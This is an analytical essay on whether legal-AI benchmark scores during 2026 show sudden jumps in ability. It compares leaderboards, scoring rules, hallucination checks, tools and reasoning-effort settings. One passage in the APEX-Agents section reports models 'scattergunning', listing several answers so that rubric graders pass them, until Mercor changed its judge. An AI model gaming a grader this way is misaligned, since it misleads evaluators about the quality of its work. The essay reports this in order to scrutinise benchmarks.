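The top LegalBench score rose by about 1.5 points during 2026, but a gain that small could easily come from differences in settings or between runs. When GPT-5 launched, Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5* reported 84.6% accuracy for it, apparently on this benchmark, which is 1.4 points below the current figure. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), who built a model for Thomson Reuters, ran LegalBench themselves and report in *Thomson* that GPT-5.4 scored 82.3%, compared with 86.0% from Vals AI.

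Scores probably stayed flat for a while partly because ambiguous questions limit how high a model can score. One sample question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Rules 4 and 5 both deal with them, but Vals AI accepts Rule 4 and marks Rule 5 wrong because it takes the question to be implicitly about the first notice of a lawsuit. A model taking the test can't ask which kind of notice was meant. If a tenth of the questions were like this, a model could be much better at law than its predecessor and score about the same.

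In the runs by Chen and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model that anyone can download, scored 83.1% on LegalBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.8%, but on Harvey's complete legal assignments Gemma scored 34.2% and Opus 86.9%. The LegalBench scores did not reflect the large gap between the two models on longer work.

Harder exam questions separate models that score almost the same on LegalBench. *GPBam* (2026) tests models on writing complete opinions for 81 cases in German public law. Opinions are scored from 0 to 100, where the official solution gets 100 and a well-written solution to a different case gets 0. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, while the other models tested scored 43.8 or below. On LegalBench, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are within 0.3 points of each other.

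*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents the first perfect score by a language model on an official LSAT. Preventing the models from reasoning before they answered lowered the best ones' scores by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning questions. Rewording the prompt or shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference. Because no later model can improve on a perfect score, the LSAT can no longer show further jumps in ability.

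### Tests from companies with something to sell

Harvey has kept running BigLaw Bench, its older test, which gives partial credit, on new models. In *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), the company says that general-purpose models rose from 60% in the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to 90% in the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

One task that shows the improvement asks for a list of statements that US evidence law doesn't count as hearsay and a list of hearsay statements that courts admit anyway. Early models mixed up the two groups or swapped them completely. Most current models sort them correctly, especially if they can search the web. A lawyer who gave this task to an old model and then to a new one could reasonably feel that the ability had appeared suddenly.

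The thirty-point gain between two generations looks more gradual when the scores in between are included. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 85.0% in May 2025 (Google, 2025), and GPT-5 scored 89.2% that August (Artificial Lawyer, *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval*, 2025). GPT-5.5 reached 91.7% in April 2026, with perfect scores on 43% of tasks (Artificial Lawyer, *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +*, 2026). Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 93.4% (Blockchain.News, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Launches With Legal AI Breakthroughs*).

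The share of credit that models missed fell from 40% to 15% in the year after GPT-4o's release, a cut of a little over 60%, and from 15% to 6.6% in the next 13 months, a cut of 56%. The gain in points shrank from 25 to 8 because there were fewer points left to gain. The first-year figures could still hide a jump, since reasoning models arrived during that year. The later scores may not cover quite the same tasks, because Harvey announced a more than fivefold expansion in February 2026.

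The data company Mercor runs a similar test, APEX: Big Law Associate, with very different results. Its *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) lists scores on 100 unpublished tasks as of September 2026. Fable 5.1 leads with 78.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 76.6%, and o3 is still seventh with 73.6%. The gain from o3 to Fable 5.1 is 5 points in well over a year. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both scored lower than GPT-5.

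One of Mercor's tasks is to draft a contract for a Virginia logistics company that will crate and ship a student-built prototype from a public university to an exhibition in Dubai. The prototype contains defense components, so the contract has to cover export controls, as well as dangerous goods, insurance and the treatment of wood packaging. Models tend to leave out written notice periods for claims and a clause, standard for American public universities, that makes payment conditional on the legislature having provided the money. The client doesn't ask for these clauses by name, so the drafter has to know to include them.

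The flat APEX scores are hard to explain by a leaked test or a ceiling, because Mercor keeps the tasks private and the best model still misses a fifth of the credit. Faulty rubrics could be holding scores down, but outsiders can't check without seeing the tasks. Despite its shortcomings, I think APEX is the best evidence that newer models have improved only slowly at answering a legal prompt in one go.

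All three companies have a stake in the scores. Descrybe's own product came first in its test. Harvey sells lawyers access to the models it scores. Mercor offers its experts to AI labs that want to do better on the tasks in its benchmark, so it benefits when models still have much room to improve. These interests affect the level of the scores more than the differences between generations, because each company scored old and new models by the same method.

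### Which intervals show a jump

The table sets the scores beside release dates. Blank cells mean that none of the studies above gives a figure.

| Model | Release | Bar exam, multiple choice | Maryland law-school grades | LegalBench | BigLaw Bench | APEX Big Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Nov 2022 | 49.2% | | 64.4% | | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 75.7% | | | | |
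| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | | D to B+ | 80.5% | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | | | 80–82% | about 60% | |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | | B to A+ | 83.8% | | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | | | 86.0% | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 93.5% | | 82.8% | | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | | B+ to A+ | 86.5% | 91.7% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | | | 88.6% | 93.4% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by Sep 2026 | | | 88.5% | | 78.7% |

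The clearest jump in ability came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the release that Bustamante says opened law. The jump appears in bar exam results under both strict and partial scoring, and LegalBench scores also rose substantially over roughly the same period.

The evidence from late 2023 to spring 2025 is less clear. Law-school grades rose by about a full letter and BigLaw Bench scores by some 25 points, while LegalBench scores barely changed. Reasoning models are the most plausible cause of any second jump, since the two tests on which results improved reward extended analysis. But o1 scored 80.4% on Vals AI's leaderboard, below the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the Maryland professors graded no models between GPT-4 Turbo and o3. Grading those models on the same exams would show whether the gain came in one release or several.

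No release since o3 stands out on any of these tests. The gains are small on LegalBench and APEX, steady on BigLaw Bench, and too small to detect in eight law-school grades. Among models that can already answer most short questions, the remaining differences may be in work that takes hours and many documents, where Gemma and Opus were 53 points apart.

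## Complete legal assignments across model generations

Harvey built its Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, partly to find out whether AI would improve at legal work as suddenly as it had at programming. When Grupen and colleagues released it in May 2026, they wrote that scores on coding benchmarks had risen in a step at about the time Harvey's engineers noticed a change in their own work. They cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". They wanted law firms to have scores that would show the same kind of change in legal work.

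### What an agent has to do

Each LAB assignment starts with an instruction of about fifty words, like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. It states what the partner wants and leaves the method to the agent. As with the Crestview memo, the agent also gets a folder of the client's documents, only some of which matter, and the legal problems are spread across several documents. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* also mentions assignments to review commercial leases and to outline the questions for a deposition, the sworn questioning of a witness before trial.

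Agents usually read the files, run some code over them and then write a draft. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, found that agents checked or revised the draft in only a minority of runs. The all-pass rate was 1.5 points higher on average for agents that checked a draft and then changed it, and 1.2 points lower for agents that stopped at the draft. Those differences are large on a benchmark where the best model completed 7% of tasks, though the reason may just be that better models revise more.

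The agent saves its work as a file, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a redline (a contract marked up with proposed insertions and deletions). AI judges grade the file against a rubric, using the all-pass rule. The rubrics average about 60 criteria, and some have hundreds.

LAB leaves out some of what makes legal work hard. The folder contains everything needed, so the agent never has to notice a missing document and ask the client for it. Vals AI also runs the tasks without internet access, so its results are weak evidence of how well models find the law. Harvey started from matters that practicing lawyers had handled, but it generated documents and scenarios to produce tasks in bulk. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi points out on his blog, LawSites, that Harvey is a dominant seller of legal AI, and that its team and research partners decided what counts as good legal work.

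Testers score models on 120 private tasks, five for each of 24 practice areas. Developers can't train on those tasks, but they can train on the public ones, which have the same format.

### Why the leaderboards disagree

Vals AI follows Harvey's method closely. It uses Harvey's tools and has two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade every task. The score is the share of tasks completed according to each judge, averaged across the two.

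Artificial Analysis wrote its own harness and instructions. Its agents get a simple tool for running code instead of Harvey's file tools and document skills, and they must name the finished file exactly as specified, while Harvey accepts a near match. In July 2026 its only judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. These choices affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.4% of tasks in Harvey's own run and 7.5% in Artificial Analysis' July run. The current version uses three judges from different developers and adds a check for hallucinations.

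Scores also change between versions of the same leaderboard, because one software fault can fail a whole task. Vals AI found and fixed a fault that hid tracked changes in Word files from the judges, so they couldn't tell which words an agent had added to a contract or struck out. The current version also compresses an agent's working history when it gets too long, instead of failing the run, and ensures that files saved in certain folders reach the judges. Harvey removed the 17 unsolvable criteria and replaced a document that didn't match its task.

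Vals AI also changed how it calculates the criterion pass rate. A criterion used to count only if both judges passed it. The rate is now the average of the two judges' results, which makes it higher. A model could easily gain several points between versions without getting any better at law. Only scores from the same version of the same leaderboard can be safely compared, which is why Vals AI reran every model.

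Mercor runs a fourth leaderboard, *Harvey LAB*, on the public tasks, which have grown to 1,749 with the addition of contract work for companies' in-house lawyers. The leaderboard's top score in November was 27.4%, plus or minus 5.4 points.

### From May to November

The table gives the share of assignments completed. The blank cells are combinations for which none of the sources here gives a figure.

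| Model | Harvey's benchmark, Harvey's run | Vals AI, November | Artificial Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% (May) | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% (May) | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% (May) | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.4% (June) | | 7.5% (July, old version) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.3% (June) | | 14.2% (July, old version) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.7% (July) | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6% | 7.1% | 8.6% (November) |
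| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14.6% | 16.3% | 15.0% (November) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 5.0% | 7.2% (November) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 27.1% | |

In May, every model completed less than 10% of the assignments. Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, taking about 22 minutes and costing about $51 per task. Two weeks later, Harvey (2026) announced a record 13.3% for Fable 5.

Those first results show no sudden step. The successive Anthropic models in Harvey's own run scored 4.2%, 7.1%, 10.4% and 13.3%. All of Harvey's published scores are multiples of 1/240, as they would be with 120 tasks and two judges, so each release added about three and a half or four finished tasks. The scores rose about as evenly as one could expect from so small a test.

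In July, Harvey (2026) called Claude Opus 5 "a meaningful step up relative to prior Opus models" based on its score of 11.7%. That is one and a half more tasks than Opus 4.8 completed and two fewer than Fable 5. A score of 12% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences this small could easily come from which tasks Harvey happened to choose.

The same problem affects claims about particular kinds of law. Harvey split its tasks into three equal groups of practice areas, found that a different model led each one, and concluded that no single model is enough. Harvey's product offers several models, so this conclusion suits its business. GPT-5.5 led the group covering regulated industries and emerging companies, but it completed only 2.1% of the 120 tasks overall. That is two or three tasks, so it can't have led by much.

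Vals AI also reports results by practice area. Averaged over all its models, agents completed 30.5% of the energy and natural resources tasks and 22.5% of the data privacy tasks, well above most models' overall scores. But agents met the largest share of individual criteria in intellectual property and in mergers. Each practice area has only five tasks, so one short or easy rubric could put an area at the top. If some areas of law do become workable before others, a test this small won't reliably show which.

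### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The change that looks most like a jump came between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. OpenAI reports that the share of assignments completed on Harvey's own benchmark rose from 4.6% to 14.6% under the same conditions. The share rose from 7.1% to 16.3% on Vals AI's leaderboard and from 8.6% to 15.0% on Artificial Analysis's. Out of 120 assignments, these gains amount to about 12, 11 and 8 more completed.

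Artificial Analysis measured a criterion pass rate of 93.8% for the newer model, up only 3.2 percentage points from 90.6% for the older one. The share of requirements missed fell by about a third, from 9.4% to 6.2%.

That cut is more than enough to explain the rise in finished work, without supposing that the new model gained a separate ability to finish assignments. Given the share of criteria it met, GPT-6 Astra completed tasks as often as it would if each had about 25 independent criteria. A model that met 93.8% of the criteria on such tasks would complete 20% of them, which is more than the 15% that GPT-6.2 Astra completed.

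It is harder to tell whether errors fell unusually fast. On BigLaw Bench, the share of missed credit fell by 56% in 13 months. At that pace, a cut of a third would take over six months, but OpenAI made a cut of that size in about two. In Harvey's run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two or three tasks, GPT-6 Astra finished five or six, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished 17 or 18. Harvey's repairs to the private tasks may have helped the two later models, but they can't explain the gap between those two if OpenAI tested both under the same conditions.

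A law firm that used only OpenAI's models would have seen a sudden improvement in November. A firm that could also use Anthropic's would have seen a much smaller one, because OpenAI was mostly catching up with Fable 5, which had already completed 16 tasks in June. The performance of the best available model rose more with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which completed 32 or 33 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard.

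All three measurements show a gain from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, so the improvement is very probably real. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 4 points. The 10-point gain on Harvey's benchmark would therefore be hard to get by luck, while the 6.4-point gain on Artificial Analysis' benchmark could be luck if taken on its own. The three measurements appear to use the same private tasks, however, so they could all be affected if those tasks happen to suit one model. GPT-6.2 finished between 1.7 and 3.2 times as many assignments as GPT-6, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

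The cost also fell, with Artificial Analysis paying $13.67 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $6.35 for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their maximum setting. Dividing by the share of assignments completed gives about $160 per finished assignment for the older model and $42 for the newer one. A firm would still have to pay a lawyer to identify the seventh of assignments that the newer model finished, and that would cost far more than the model.

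By the strictest standard, the share of legal assignments with usable work jumped from one in twelve to one in seven with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is still well short of opening a profession to unsupervised agents.

### Models out of order

A recent model generation does not necessarily complete more legal assignments. Claude Fable 5.2 completes 5.0% of assignments on Vals AI's leaderboard, at $19.37 per task, and ranks 37th of 44 models. Meta's Muse Ember completes 25.0% at 12 cents per task, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Flash completes 13.3% at 9 cents. Yet according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Fable 5.2 leads a test of long engineering and research problems and ranks third on Mercor's test of professional work.

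Refusals don't seem to explain much here, although Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to other models. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting every task on which another model helped as a failure lowered Fable 5.1's LAB score from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task.

Training on legal assignments is a more promising explanation. In August 2026, Harvey described Tenet, which it made by further training the freely available model Kimi K3 on about 1,750 assignments built like LAB's. The training rewarded the model for each criterion it met and each underlying legal issue it solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. Tenet completed almost twice as many of the private tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of 9 points.

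That is about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, but Tenet's gain took two months on roughly 150 chips, without a new model generation. Harvey reports that Tenet also improved on legal tests it hadn't trained on, so it probably learned more than the format of one benchmark. If this is typical, a model's score on legal assignments depends heavily on whether its developer chose to train it for them. OpenAI says it has made law a research priority and given it a dedicated team. A profession could then seem to open with a particular release because the developer had focused on it, and a generally stronger rival model could still do worse.

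### The hallucination check

The order of models changes again when testers count invented facts. A rubric mostly lists what the work must contain, so a memo can meet every criterion and still describe a clause that doesn't exist. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey to compare every deliverable with its source documents. A task loses its credit only for material hallucinations, not for minor errors that are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

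Vals AI has no such check, so comparing the two leaderboards gives a rough idea of the check's effect. If a model's material hallucinations occur at random across tasks, at an average of h per task, the share of its tasks with none is about e^(−h). Multiplying that share by the model's Vals AI score gives a predicted score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

| Model | Vals AI | Material hallucinations per task | Predicted with check | Artificial Analysis |
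| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The predictions are close for five of the seven models, even though the two testers use different harnesses and judges. For those five, the hallucination check accounts for most of the difference between the leaderboards. Muse Wonder Full is 7 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra without the check and 2 points behind with it. The predictions don't fit Qwen 4 Max and Fable 5.2, so something else about the testing must matter for them.

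Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra set up for legal work, has the highest score with the check, at 20.8%. Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's ranking, which doesn't use the check. No Gemini 4 models are among the top fifteen entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, either because hallucinations made them fail too many tasks or because nobody has tested them there.

Which ranking to trust depends on how the reader will use the memo. A partner who plans to verify every statement might prefer the Muse draft, since it is more likely to have covered everything. For someone who plans to rely on the memo, OpenAI's low hallucination rate matters more than the extra criteria Muse meets. But OpenAI already had that advantage before its autumn gain. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06, so the newer model improved by being more complete.

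### APEX-Agents and the February headline

The best-known claim of a jump in legal work came from a different benchmark, *APEX-Agents*, which Mercor developed with Harvey and the software company Box to test banking, consulting and legal work. Teams of professionals acted out projects lasting five to ten days, producing an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote tasks that an agent has to complete from those files, using email, calendar, spreadsheets and other applications.

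Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* includes a sample law task about a ship accident. The agent must use a claim summary, the legal authority and a survey of the ship to work out two companies' maximum liability under the US Oil Pollution Act, and write a memo. The three rubric criteria are the exact figure for each company ($56,709,300 in both cases) and the conclusion that their liability is equal. The law tasks average 4.57 criteria each, and experts estimated that each would take a professional 2.4 hours on average.

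Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 29.8% of the tasks on a single attempt. AI News' *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026) presented this as a turnaround for the legal profession. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said "jumping from 18.4% to 29.8% in a few months is insane".

The headline overstated what this meant for lawyers. Both percentages cover all three professions, and 18.4% was the score of the previous Anthropic model, Opus 4.5. The best score in *APEX-Agents* in January was 24.0%, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the best score overall rose by about 6 points, while the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 11.

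Most of Anthropic's gain came from consulting. Its score there rose from 13% to nearly 33%, according to Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*. The three professions have equal numbers of tasks, so Opus 4.6 must have averaged about 28% on banking and law together, up from about 21% for Opus 4.5.

Other evidence from that month also suggests that law scores changed little. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had the best law score, 25.9%. On February 24, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) announced a new leader in corporate law with 26.6% in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*. If they ranked models by completed tasks, Opus 4.6 had scored no higher than that, but they may have ranked by partial credit, in which case it could have completed more.

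The new leader had also received targeted training. The startup Applied Compute had trained GLM-4.7, a freely available model, on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks. The original model often failed to open the right documents and ran code in only 19% of its attempts, compared with 98% after training. Mercor sells this kind of training data, so it has an interest in the result, but the change in behavior is specific and plausible.

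Law scores rose much further over the rest of the year. In the autumn, GPT-6 Astra led the law tasks. It completed 67.9% according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* and 73.4% in the listing that includes the ship accident. In February, Foody had said he expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of the year.

Some of the rise did not come from better legal work. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercor discovered in early July that models were raising their scores by "scattergunning", or giving several answers to questions that had only one. The rubrics checked whether the right answer was present, so giving several answers improved the chance of passing. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, and in September it published a revised benchmark with 80 tasks per profession and a judge that gives no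 credit for answers that hedge in this way.

Under the new judge, some older models lost more than 20% on the share of tasks completed, while most of the newest lost nothing. But Mercor also made the tasks more specific, and scores went up overall. The difference between January's and September's scores is therefore not a reliable measure of progress. Still, the rise from about 26% to about 70% is too large to be due to those changes alone, given that the newest models seldom hedge.

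Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised benchmark in September, completing 68.6% of tasks across the three professions. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, though it completed only 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Mercor ranks some of its tables by completed tasks and others by partial credit, so the November figure may reflect partial credit instead of completed tasks.

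GPT-6 Astra met individual requirements about equally often on the two benchmarks but completed far more of Mercor's tasks. It earned 88.9% of the partial credit on Mercor's law tasks and met 90.6% of the criteria on LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's LAB. It completed 73.4% of Mercor's tasks and 8.6% of Harvey's. The harnesses and judges differ, and LAB-AA also penalizes hallucinations, but GPT-6 Astra hardly hallucinates. Most of the gap must come from the number of requirements per task, which is about five for Mercor and about sixty for Harvey. One could reasonably conclude from Mercor's tasks that corporate legal work opened to agents during 2026, and from Harvey's that it remained closed.

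On still larger jobs, agents also miss most of the individual criteria. In Harvey's separate due diligence test, a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents, far more than a model can read at once. In the results Harvey published in August, no standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

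## Whether the model or the tools around it caused the gains

Higher scores on legal work can come from better search tools, different instructions or more computing as well as from a new model, though people who say that a release opened law to AI credit the model. Separating these causes requires tests that change one thing and keep everything else the same. Legal research suits such tests because a tester can take away an agent's search tools and ask the same questions again.

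### Legal research with and without search

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a benchmark of 413 questions on US law. Fifteen practicing attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. In one, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers. The compressors fail, the manufacturer that guaranteed them goes bankrupt, and the company stops paying the leasing firm. The company asks whether it may stop paying and whether the leasing firm is responsible for the defects. The answer to both is no, because Virginia law makes a business's payments under this kind of lease unconditional once it has accepted the goods.

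An answer counts as correct only if it meets every rubric criterion, nine on average, and every web address it cites is valid and leads to the authority named. GPT-5.4 grades the answers. Before relying on it, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade 341 criteria and compared the model's grades with the majority's. The model matched the majority 87.4% of the time, and the attorneys matched it 83.4% of the time.

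The agents can search the web and a case-law database called CourtListener, read pages, and look things up in documents they have already collected. With these tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly, the best result among 13 models, compared with 8.7% without them. The comparison isn't exact, because the run without tools also had to answer in one go. The citation check probably lowered its score too, since a model without search has to recall web addresses from memory. But partial credit also fell, from 85.4% with tools to 63.0% without. The tools therefore cut the credit Opus missed by 60%. On BigLaw Bench, Harvey's older test, a cut of that size took about a year of new models after GPT-4o.

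Without tools, the 13 models scored between 2% and 9%. With tools, they scored between 13% and 43%, so even the weakest, GPT-5.4 mini, beat every model working from memory. But the stronger models gained far more from the tools. Opus gained 34 points, while GPT-5.4 mini gained only 10. The models differ mostly in how well they use the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored higher than MiniMax-M3 from memory (6.5% to 2.9%) but lower with search (20.8% to 29.8%).

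A model can make many tool calls without using the tools well. Opus made about 29 calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and got 15.5% of the questions right. On the trailer question, Kimi made 174 calls and covered every point in the rubric, but it cited no authority and failed. Opus made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities, but it missed one point and also failed. Search also doesn't resolve conflicts between authorities. Agents fully answered 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on the first kind.

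### Keeping the tools and changing the model

Vals AI, which built the benchmark, has since run many more models on its 208 private questions, with the same tools and judge. The table shows some successive models from three developers, taken from the November 5 leaderboard in its *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Only the model changes between rows. Tokens are a rough measure of how much the agent read and wrote.

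| Model | Fully correct | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5% | 1.4 million | $3.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | 0.7 million | $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 3.1 million | $6.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | 9.9 million | $23.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.4% | 3.7 million | $7.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | 7.5 million | $21.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 1.5 million | $10.58 |
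| Kimi K2.6 | 15.9% | 7.6 million | $1.52 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.2% | 3.3 million | $3.47 |

Kimi's 30-point gain from K2.6 to K3 is nearly as large as the gain Opus 4.8 got from having tools at all. On the older version of Artificial Analysis' test, K2.6 completed none of the assignments and K3 completed 26.7%, according to Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi. So a new model can produce a large jump in usable work with no change in the tools around it. But K3 was mostly catching up, since Opus 4.8 was already close to K3's score on legal research.

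Opus 5 got 24 more of the 208 questions right than Opus 4.8, which raised the best score. It also used more than four times as many tokens per question, so some of its advantage may come from doing more research on each one. However, Opus 5.5 used three times as many tokens per question as Opus 5 and scored lower.

GPT-6 Astra did worse at legal research than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, told Artificial Lawyer in September that GPT-6 Astra was "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Both findings may be right, because Harvey mostly tests work on client-supplied documents rather than legal research.

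The leading scores have barely moved since Opus 5, which was out by July. In November Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, one question ahead of Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max, which tied at 55.3%. With 208 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the leaders are indistinguishable. Their prices differ much more, with Muse Spark at 59 cents per question and Fable 5.1 at $23.

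### Adding legal search to the same model

OpenAI's Astra for Law comes close to a test of the tools alone, because OpenAI didn't train a new model for it. The company gave GPT-6 Astra, and later GPT-6.2 Astra, an index of legal sources and instructions for researching a question, weighing the authorities and writing the answer.

At the September launch, OpenAI said Astra for Law answered 54% of 200 Legal Research Bench questions correctly, against 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. Both ran at the highest reasoning setting, according to Business Standard. On case-law questions, the legal version also found 24% more of the cases in the reference answers. Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* notes that OpenAI ran this evaluation itself.

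A later figure suggests a smaller gain. In November, OpenAI put the September version's score at about 46%, apparently on the 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% on those questions, so the gain was about 7 points, less than half of what OpenAI reported at launch. One reason may be that Vals AI's standard tools already include a case-law database, which leaves less for a legal index to add. Another may be that the launch questions came from a set that Vals AI licenses to developers, who can adjust their instructions until the score on it improves. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since scores on two sets of about 200 questions can easily differ by 5 points.

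By the 46% figure, Astra for Law did no better in September than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did with Vals AI's standard tools. By November 16, Astra for Law had reached 53.8%, or 112 of the 208 questions. OpenAI describes this as rapid progress by its legal research team, but in those two months the underlying model also changed from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, and the index grew by 34%. Vals AI's November 5 leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own, so the 8-point gain can't be divided among these changes.

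A legal search index should help less with complete assignments like Harvey's, because they come with all the documents the agent needs. On Harvey's own benchmark, the legal version raised the share of completed assignments from 14.6% to 16.2%, or two more assignments out of 120. On Artificial Analysis' version, the share rose from 15.0% to 20.8%, or seven more, and OpenAI leads its announcement with this larger gain.

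The two tests may disagree partly because Artificial Analysis checks for hallucinations, and Astra for Law makes half as many material ones as the ordinary model. But the ordinary model makes so few that this probably affects the result on only one assignment. Harvey's harness also includes document skills that Artificial Analysis' lacks, so OpenAI's instructions may provide guidance that agents in Harvey's harness already have. Nobody has published a test of that explanation.

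The rest of the gain may be luck. On Artificial Analysis' test, the share of criteria met rose only from 93.8% to 94.4%. When the ordinary model ran at different settings, each extra point of criteria met came with about two more points of completed work. At that rate, this 0.6-point rise would lift the completed share from 15% to only about 16%, or one or two more assignments out of 120. That is close to the two extra assignments that the legal version completed on Harvey's benchmark. By comparison, switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra had added about 12 assignments on Harvey's benchmark and about 8 on Artificial Analysis' test.

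### How much computing the model uses

Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers or takes its next step. This setting, called reasoning effort, does not change the model or its tools. The table shows its effect on complete legal assignments in the November results from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Effort setting | Assignments completed | Criteria met | Cost per assignment |
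| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 8.6% | 90.6% | $13.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | $2.49 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | 13.3% | 92.5% | $3.86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Extra high | 12.8% | 92.7% | $4.31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | $6.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Medium | 6.4% | 89.3% | $9.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | 7.2% | 91.0% | $39.84 |

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra from medium to maximum effort added 6.9 points, slightly more than the 6.4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum. A firm that switched from the old model at maximum to the new one at medium would have seen no improvement in the work, but its bill would have fallen by more than four-fifths. That saving might matter as much as better drafts to a firm that found $13.67 per draft too expensive.

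The November release can look like a jump in usable work or a large price cut for the same work, depending on the effort setting. Published scores mostly show the maximum setting, which makes it look more like a jump. More effort doesn't reliably help. For example, maximum effort quadrupled the cost of Fable 5.2 and produced one more finished assignment out of 120.

### Better harnesses for the same model

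People outside the AI labs can also improve results by changing the tools and instructions a model works with. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran several models on the 1,251 public tasks in Harvey's benchmark, first in ordinary coding harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and then with a legal framework added. The framework gives the agent written procedures for different kinds of legal work and tools that check dates, figures and citations. It also requires an audit before the agent hands anything in. Geng and Liu had found that agents without the framework usually drafted once and stopped, leaving out facts and figures that were in the documents.

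With the framework, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of the criteria, up from 79.8%, and completed 11.0% of the tasks, up from 3.8%. GPT-5.4 mini met 82.0% of the criteria with the framework, more than GPT-5.5 did without it, so by this measure the framework helped the smaller model at least as much as replacing it with the larger one would have.

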